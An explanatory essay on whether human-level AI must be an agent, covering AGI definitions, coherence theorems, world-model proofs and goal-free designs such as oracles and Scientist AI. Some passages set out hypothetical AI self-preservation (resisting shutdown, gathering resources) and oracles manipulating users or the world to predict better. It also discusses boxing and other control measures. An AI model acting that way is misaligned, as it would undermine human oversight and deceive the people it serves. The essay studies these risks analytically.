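# Must Human-Level AI Be an Agent, and Must It Outperform People at Everything?

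## The two claims and their terms

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. It has been a goal of the field since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their co-authors introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal. According to Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), they already meant machines that would do what only people had done before. Human-level AI with broad abilities is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across virtually all tasks of human interest.

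Forecasts often include two claims about human-level AI. The first is that it must be an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The second is that it must go on to outperform people at everything.

Either claim could hold without the other. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. One that answered any question in science, law or medicine better than the best specialist, but sent no messages and ran no programs, would outperform people without being an agent. Another machine might run a small firm for years, finding suppliers, chasing debts and changing its plans when orders fall, but only about as well as an ordinary manager. Like nearly every human, it would be an agent that does not outperform people.

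Existing machines show the same split on a smaller scale. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, is superhuman at that task, but few people call it an agent, because it only predicts. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room, checks for dust and starts on its own, so it has a modest claim to being an agent, but it doesn't clean better than a person with a broom.

### Why it might have to be an agent

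The strongest version of the claim is that nothing could reach human level without agency, even in principle, so a single human-level oracle would refute it. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, come close to this view. Chai is a computer scientist and Railton a philosopher, both at the University of Michigan. They argue that an agent acts on an expectation and, when the outcome differs, uses the difference to correct its picture of the world, so every action is also an experiment. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and that, according to its developers, improved as they removed human input.

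The argument shows that acting is a good way to learn, but not that it is the only way. AlphaFold learned from recorded data, and a system could also practise in training and only answer questions afterwards. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) goes further and suggests, as a hypothesis for research, that general intelligence might emerge from distributed systems that contain no discrete agent.

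A more cautious version of the claim is that human-level AI could exist without agency, but competition will favour agents. Chai and Railton's example is the driverless taxi. A passenger wants to name a destination rather than give instructions for every turn, and the car has no time to consult a human controller in the split second before a collision. This prediction depends on markets and rivalry, so laws, prices and insurers could make it false.

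Training may also produce agency that developers did not intend. They might set out to build an oracle, train a large network to answer questions, and find that the network had acquired goal-directedness, a tendency to steer towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances, because steering helped it to score well. An agreement to build only oracles would keep agents out of the world if competition were the only pressure towards them, but not if training produces them unintentionally.

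### Outperforming whom, and at what

The least demanding standard is to match the median person across most cognitive tasks. A machine at this level could still be worse than a good accountant at accounting and a good translator at translation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets AGI at this level. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are, though they still lack generality.

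Beating the best person at every task is a much higher standard, mostly because of the word "every". The claim is false if even one living person still does better at one task.

Large organisations set an even higher standard, since a laboratory or a company can do things that none of its members can. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence (ASI) above this standard. In its most concrete form, their test compares the machine with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because experts with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. A system that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks, and no higher, falls between their AGI and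 their ASI.

Whether machines replace people at work is a separate question because it also depends on price. People can keep their jobs when a machine that outperforms them all is expensive, yet lose them to a cheap one of middling ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the term "Replacement AI" for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Genewein and colleagues consider a related threshold, "human obsolescence", at which a machine working alone does as well as the same machine working with a large group of people. They decline to define ASI that way, partly because people would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

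### What each definition builds in

Some definitions of AGI make one or both claims true regardless of the evidence. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is quoted in *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The overview also summarises the five levels of AGI that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. These run from "Emerging", for a system comparable to unskilled people, to "Superhuman", for one that outperforms all skilled people.

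| Definition | Comparison | Range of tasks | Autonomy required? | Superiority required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Yes | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent AGI" | The median skilled person | Most non-physical tasks | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues: "Superhuman" | Every skilled person | Non-physical tasks | No | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of cognition | No | No |
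| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Large groups of experts | Virtually all human activity | No | Yes |

The charter's definition includes autonomy and superiority at most paid work, so adopting it settles nothing about machines themselves. The question becomes whether anyone will build a system that meets the definition. The definition also leaves no name for a machine that can do whatever an adult can do but acts only when someone asks it to.

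The charter's term "autonomous" is also imprecise. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human approval or correction, and a highly autonomous system could still be pursuing goals that somebody else chose. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grades definitions of AGI by how well an independent judge could apply them. The charter gets only a middling mark on autonomy, on the grounds that replacing a worker implies some position on it but the charter doesn't state one. That seems a little harsh, since the charter's definition opens with "highly autonomous", but the definition does leave open who sets the goals.

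A comparison with "humans" often leaves at least three choices unstated, according to Aguilera Briones: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Genewein and colleagues, for example, mistakenly equate their AGI, which is at the level of the median human, with Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level, for which METR gives the standard as the median *skilled* human. These two standards are far apart in subjects most people haven't learned, such as tax law or Portuguese.

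Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI includes neither claim. An AGI need only match a well-educated adult, and they leave out physical skills and specialised know-how because they are defining human-level AI, not what they call "economy-level AI". They do test planning, defined as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, so the definition requires a component of agency but doesn't require the machine to carry out its plan. They separately define Self-Sustaining AI as AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. They also note that strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

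METR's working definition brings in agency indirectly. It requires AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. A system probably couldn't finish such a project if a person had to approve each step. Other definitions are purely financial. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

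### Agency by degrees

Researchers have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), and the leading companies still differ. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. Both descriptions allow for the user to choose the goal and the machine to choose how to pursue it.

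Chai and Railton do without a single threshold. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals and spending resources on them
- attaching expected values to the available actions
- selecting an action and starting it
- planning over time and monitoring progress
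- learning when outcomes differ from expectations
- doing all of this without outside control

A thermostat can do very little: it has one target, one sensor and one switch, and it neither learns nor weighs alternatives. Yet *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as the classic simple agent because it has a crude model of the room (switch on, temperature rises) and can act on the room. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the option that best serves its goals. A thermostat does not meet this definition because it does not compare actions.

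A car's route planner compares many routes by estimated travel time, picks the fastest and recalculates when the driver misses a turn, but it cannot steer the car. Software of this kind, which computes and presents options while people decide and act, is called tool AI. In 2012 the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky proposed it as a pattern for advanced AI.

A chess engine such as AlphaZero plans ahead, evaluates new positions and selects its own moves, so it ranks high on several of the seven capacities. However, its environment is limited to a chessboard, and its goal never changes.

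A chatbot has nearly the reverse profile, with a wide range and little initiative. The earlier versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, and Chai and Railton hesitate to attribute agency to them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) rules out basic chatbots altogether, because they turn inputs into outputs and make no lasting change to their environment. Unlike the thermostat, the language model inside a chatbot has no connection to the world of its own and relies on a person at a keyboard to provide one.

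A coding agent given a fault to repair reads the files, makes a plan, edits the program, runs the tests, studies the errors and tries again. Its model may be the same one that answers questions in a chatbot. Much of the difference comes from the scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory or instructions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in open environments as the marks of such systems, and notes that each has precedents but their combination in one general-purpose system is new. If a scaffold can add this much agency without changing what the model knows, intelligence alone does not determine how much agency a system has.

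### Goals from within, and AI as only a tool

People set the goal in all five cases, and some researchers think this rules out genuine agency. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) examine AI systems along five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. For each, they ask whether the structure lies within the system or in the scaffolding engineers put around it. They call a system "agentic" if its competence resides in engineered workflows and "agentive" if its capabilities arise from within, and they hold that only agentive systems have genuine agency. A coding agent would be agentic if its scaffold held its task list, its memory and its rule for when to stop.

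Xing and colleagues regard the gap as an engineering problem and propose a design to close it, the Goal-Identity-Configurator. It breaks goals into smaller ones, revises its identity over time, regulates itself, and tries out its options in a separately trained world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. It keeps learning from real and simulated experience. Xing and colleagues describe such systems as remaining under human oversight, so a system whose goals come from within can still be under human control.

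In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set stricter conditions for an autonomous agent. It must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the sustained source of its interactions with its environment. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) is more permissive. It allows an agent to start from goals it was given, provided the agent can develop new ones while pursuing them.

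Chai and Railton accept that the goals of present systems mostly come from their users, and that the systems are free only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. That freedom is still considerable. A passenger who names a destination does not choose the lane, the speed or when to brake. Similarly, a machine that chooses its own means can do things its user did not foresee, even when the user sets the goal.

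The claim that human-level AI must be an agent depends largely on what counts as an agent. If a thermostat counts, the claim is true but trivial. If an agent must generate its own goals, the claim is very hard to defend, because a machine could apparently do an adult's intellectual work just by following instructions. The version worth testing uses a standard between these two, where an agent must plan and act over long periods towards goals, wherever those goals come from.

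Other writers deny that AI is an agent to any degree. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) rejects the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", arguing that agency requires forethought, intentionality and the ability to regulate and reflect on oneself, all of which machines currently lack. Rehak argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, that ChatGPT's apparent spontaneity comes from random parameters its developers added, and that "autonomous" driving is only automated driving. Rehak adds that talk of agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build and deploy these systems.

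The point about responsibility is a good one, and it is consistent with the graded account, since a company can be answerable for a coding agent that makes plans. Rehak also says that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, which is harder to accept because a chess engine stores and evaluates the position on the board. Both writers are describing the machines of 2025. Margaryan qualifies the claim with "currently", and Rehak explains the behaviour of AI systems by their makers' design decisions only "as long as there is no AGI".

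## Mathematical results on intelligence and goals

Some arguments that human-level AI must be an agent use mathematics. They usually start from coherence theorems, which link conditions on preferences to behaviour that maximises expected utility. Forecasters have used these theorems to argue that any sufficiently capable machine will pursue goals. Newer theorems, from 2025 and 2026, concern the world models that agents need in order to reach varied goals.

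### From preferences to expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices fit this formula. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms:

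| Axiom | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries: it prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Preferences form a ranking and never run in a circle |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one the agent prefers |
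| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q between 0 and 1 | Good enough odds of the best option make the risk of the worst worth taking, and bad enough odds do not |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

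The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to a weekend at home, and a weekend at home to a week of flu. Give Rome a utility of 1 and flu a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 60% chance of Rome and a 40% chance of flu, the weekend at home has a utility of 0.6. The agent will then give up the weekend at home for a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of flu, but not for a 50% chance of each. It only has to choose as if it were calculating utilities, whether or not it actually does.

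### The money pump

The theorem does not show whether any real system satisfies the axioms. Money-pump arguments, which describe series of trades that leave an agent with a sure loss, are meant to show that a capable system would.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with A and pays a trader 1 to swap it for C. It then pays 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. An agent with transitive preferences would refuse at least one of the swaps.

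According to the argument about AI, which generalises from this case, capable systems avoid sure losses. To do so they must satisfy the axioms, so they maximise expected utility. Such systems pursue goals, and may therefore gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with most goals. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) traces this reasoning to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Critics have objected to each step of the argument.

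### Do capable systems avoid sure losses?

Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circular preferences as in the money pump. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, describes a board with three members. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The board's preferences are therefore intransitive, even though each member's are transitive. Companies compete hard and poor decisions can ruin them, yet boards still vote, presumably because nobody exploits the flaw or because voting has advantages that outweigh it.

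A machine could be in the same position. Its circular preferences would harm it only if somebody knew about them, wanted to exploit them and had the right goods to trade. People are usually taken advantage of through fraud, threats or a trader's better information, and satisfying the axioms would not protect a machine from any of these.

Consistency also has disadvantages. Achieving it takes effort that developers could instead spend on making the machine better at finance, for example. Exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable, so a real system could at best approximate it. Bales adds another disadvantage for machines that design their own successors. If a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to exchange C for A, which the original machine would consider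 worse than wasting the money because it prefers C to A.

Bales concludes that capable machines will probably not fully satisfy the axioms, but accepts that the risk of exploitation may bring them closer to doing so. This effect should be strongest where exploitation is likely, as it is for a system that trades with strangers and will meet people looking for loopholes. A system that schedules bridge repairs probably won't meet such people.

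### Preferences with gaps

A system could also avoid every sure loss without satisfying the axioms. Thornley reviewed the theorems that AI researchers had cited and found none that connects sure losses to expected utility in the way the argument requires. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that guarantee a net loss.

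The closest result is the complete class theorem. According to the theorem, a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances exactly when no other policy dominates it, that is, does better in some circumstances and worse in none. However, the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks a capable system could do without the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, even though the agent prefers the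 egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

A gap in an agent's preferences can lead to a loss. The agent starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since it has no preference between them. A trader then offers the egg back for a dollar. The agent also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it might accept. It would then have the egg it started with and a dollar less.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg, and the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so it keeps the album. It never acts against a preference, because it did not prefer the trader's offer to the album. Thornley shows that this rule works against every money pump for completeness, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows in advance which trades are coming, can predict its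 own later choices and remembers what it has turned down. Such an agent never takes a sure loss, but it doesn't maximise expected utility.

Without completeness, the case for the other axioms weakens too. The money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book all assume completeness. The case for continuity has a further problem, according to Bales, because agents that violate it do not suffer a sure loss. They may instead pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or far smaller. This may be odd, but it isn't clearly incompetent if the outcome is terrible enough.

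Some readers thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. In a reply to *There are no coherence theorems*, one preferred a looser definition covering any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. In another reply, a reader called the title plainly wrong and asked for a stronger case against completeness. The looser definition is reasonable, and Dutch book arguments would meet it. But some kind of consistency is not enough to support the forecast that capable machines will maximise expected utility, and the egg and the album are a counterexample to that step however one defines the term.

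### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if capable systems did maximise expected utility, they might not pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Shah made this objection in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Suppose a robot lies on the ground and twitches. Let h be a complete history of the world, and let U(h) = 1 if the robot makes exactly the movements in h that its program would produce at each point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise. The robot always achieves a utility of 1, the highest possible, so it maximises expected utility. A similar function exists for any other behaviour, so we can't infer anything about what a machine will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

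The axioms do not determine what counts as an outcome, so by the same construction, the agent in the money pump need not be irrational, because it might value the sequence A, C, B, A itself. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up in the same place, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

Coherence rules out more when only the final result matters. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that values only the state at some final time, in a setting where each state and action fully determine the next state. Suppose the agent's policy leads to X from one starting point and to Y from another, although it could have reached either from both. This policy can be optimal only if the agent values X and Y equally. But if earlier steps can also earn rewards, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards,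 as *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes.

The inference to goals therefore needs another premise, that the machine's preferences are about results rather than the steps it takes. Training may well make this true. Developers who score a coding system on whether the finished program works will favour policies that reach that result and penalise wasteful detours. However, this depends on how people train machines, and it would not hold for every possible human-level system. Bales similarly argues that expected utility theory becomes informative about AI only after one has narrowed down the utility functions a machine is likely to have, for example by studying current training methods.

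### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) agrees that a coherent machine could in principle behave in any way at all. But she argues that because forecasts are about probabilities, coherence matters if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out.

Grace also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave the same way for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees. Similarly, a twitching robot might have preferences that conflict with its twitching, which would give it a reason to change even though some utility function fits its behaviour perfectly.

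A shopping assistant is a more realistic example. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership worse than the $5 one. If the assistant cares about both the membership and the money, it has treated these preferences inconsistently. Pressure to correct this can come from the assistant itself, its developers, or competition with assistants that waste less.

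Grace expects such corrections to make a system more goal-directed. For example, a system that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing earlier work, and would achieve more under any one of them.

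Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because the pressure towards coherence may be weak. People still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. If a system has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, it also isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply to it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) includes the same condition, describing some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that are already minimally goal-directed. In a reply to Grace, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that expected utility maximisation, when defined by behaviour alone, fits every system and so cannot explain what it means to have a goal. He considered this a bigger problem than the lack of a better probabilistic argument.

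Grace's argument applies only to machines that already have goals, so it does not show that human-level AI must be an agent. It gives a reason to expect that a machine with a few loosely held goals will come to pursue them more consistently, but not that an oracle with no preferences about what happens after it answers will develop goals.

### World models inside agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have an internal representation of the world. For such agents, the theorem rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The theorem assumes that an agent is competent, but not that its preferences are consistent.

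The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

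The theorem measures competence against the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, an agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

The proof shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.7. An investigator doesn't know this number but has a robot that is good at reaching goals. The investigator gives the robot an either-or goal: press the button ten times, and have the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action reveals which alternative it is aiming for.

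When r is 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is only 35%, so an ideal robot bets on more than 6. When r is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is 62%, so the robot switches to betting on at most 7. The investigator can infer from this switch that the median number of openings is 7 out of 10, and so estimate the probability of the door opening at 0.7. More presses give a finer estimate. The investigator can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result to build a world model that can simulate the whole environment, without looking inside the robot.

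For any agent that meets the conditions with n greater than 1, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must contain a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. At depth 10,001, its error is at most about 0.022. For a rare event with a probability of 0.001, however, the bound for the more competent agent at depth 101 is nearly five times the probability itself, so that agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

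The result depends on the goals having several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that when goals concern only the next state, an agent can be optimal at all of them without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Such an agent need not contain a world model.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and longer recordings made them competent at longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered models still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, although the environment was tiny compared with any real one.

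The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also implies that no agent can be sure of reaching long-term goals in a domain whose workings it cannot learn. This limit applies to people as well as machines, so it gives no reason to think that machines will stop at human level.

### Randomness and hidden states

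Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half. This is because an agent that flips a coin between the alternatives in an either-or goal is already at least half as successful as the best possible agent, yet we can learn nothing from its choices. If δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

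The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It works because the goals in the proof don't require skilful movement. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the button and press it often enough, so the only decision that matters is which alternative to bet on at the start, and the agent must know the true probability to bet well.

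Cifuentes points out that this result depends on how the goals are defined. The goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

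Cifuentes also found a simpler test for agents that do not randomise. Each goal has only two alternatives, which are that the door either opens r times in a row or stays shut s times in a row. With the button from the earlier example, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.343, four have a probability of 0.240, and a single failure has a probability of 0.3. An ideal robot will therefore bet on three openings over one failure, but on one failure over four openings. From these two choices, we can tell that the button's probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. An agent's choices can therefore reveal a world model even if the agent isn't competent at very complicated goals.

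### From world model to agent

All of these theorems start with an agent and show that it contains a world model. None proves the converse, that a system with a world model must be an agent, and a simple example shows that this is false. A file could list every transition probability in an environment, and a program could look up entries on request. The file would be a perfect world model, but neither it nor the program would have a goal in that environment or act in it. Designs such as Scientist AI rely on the converse being false, since they are meant to understand the world without trying to change it.

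However, turning such a model into an agent may not take much work. As Richens and colleagues note, an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. Even if the developers built only the model, which is consistent with the mathematical results, someone else who had the file could add a planning program, give it a goal and connect it to the controls.

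## Designs without goals and the case for agents

Several researchers have proposed designs that leave out goals or the means to act on them, so that people can use a system's knowledge and still make the decisions. Critics answer that agents would be faster and more intelligent than such systems, and that these systems would tend to become agents anyway.

### Tools, oracles, services and short horizons

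In the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky begins his case for tool AI with Google Maps, which he says plans routes far better than he can. The software calculates the best route and only displays it, whereas an agent would calculate the route in the same way and then follow it. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can choose to build software that only displays its results. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its best answers with a score for each.

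The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes Karnofsky's proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against it. Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because neither step instructs it to bring about the result.

The display step is harder for complex plans. A route fits on a screen, but a plan for curing a cancer might rest on millions of calculations, and the software has to select a few to show. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern cites, points out that a summary could omit a drawback that matters to people or make the plan look as attractive as possible. If developers picked summaries by how well users received them, they would be selecting the software's outputs for their effects on people, which the design was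 meant to avoid.

Even Google Maps is a doubtful example of a pure tool. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic it reports on, and Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue. The route planner alone is a tool, but together with the company's tests and millions of drivers, it looks more like an agent with revenue as its goal.

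An oracle can have the goal of answering questions correctly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this design in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Developers would confine the oracle to a "box" with no way to act except by answering. They could check some answers with little effort, such as the factors of a huge number, which are hard to find but easy to multiply together. For other kinds of question, they could check a random sample with more effort.

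An oracle with the goal of maximising its accuracy could steer users towards easy questions or make the world easier to predict. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes the bank fail. The oracle's concept of "staying inside the box" might also change as it learned more about the world. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give great power to whoever controlled it.

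In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a third design, called comprehensive AI services. A large collection of services, each with a limited task, would together have general ability, and no single system would have an overall goal. A drug company might use one service to search for molecules, another to design the trial and another to draft the application to the regulator. Drexler argued that such narrow systems would outcompete agents economically, despite the benefits of agency.

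Bostrom had objected to a similar idea in 2014. He argued that the economy contains too many tasks, and they change too quickly, for people to write special software for each one, so software that learns new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's proposal partly answers this objection by making the development of new services a service too. But people or software must still decide what the services should do next. Leaving these decisions to people limits the services to a human pace, while software that made them over months, towards a fixed result, would be an agent.

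Developers could also build an agent with a short planning horizon, often called a myopic system. An agent that optimizes only for the next hour's results has no reason to acquire power for use next year. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists a short horizon among the ways to make an agent safer, along with narrowing its knowledge and restricting its actions.

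YouTube shows why companies might not keep such a limit. Its recommendation system used to predict which video a user would watch next. Engineers then switched to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, and took the later effects of each recommendation into account. This longer horizon was valuable because it let the system influence people. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

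### How Scientist AI separates prediction from action

Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed of these designs. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Bengio and colleagues want it to speed up research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help build more intelligent AI safely.

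They also argue that the AI could design experiments without being an agent. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and both give a 90% chance that a test will be positive. Running that test would not help choose between them. But if the first theory gives a 90% chance that a second test will be positive and the other gives 10%, a positive result would raise the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%. Ordinary software can make this comparison from the predicted probabilities and recommend the second test to a scientist.

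Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published the formal version a year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, and may pick up their deceptions and their wish to survive along with their knowledge. Scientist AI would first turn each source in its training data into "contextualised" statements. A flat-earth website's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a record that the website made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements would go in as facts.

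The system then learns a predictor, Q. Given some context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ contains the probabilities before training and Dₙ is the set of n records. When a record reports a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim itself is true. A user can then ask whether the Earth is accelerating upwards, and not only what somebody would say about it.

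For difficult questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability and combines the probabilities, and people can inspect the statements.

Training uses a measure of error that equals zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The ban covers picking the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, since those forecasts might have come true because they changed events. Developers may add the actual outcomes to the records for a later training run, but may not use them to reward the current predictor.

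This rule addresses the oracle's incentive to make the world easier to predict. A predictor may forecast that its answer would start a bank run, but training never rewards the predictor for starting one.

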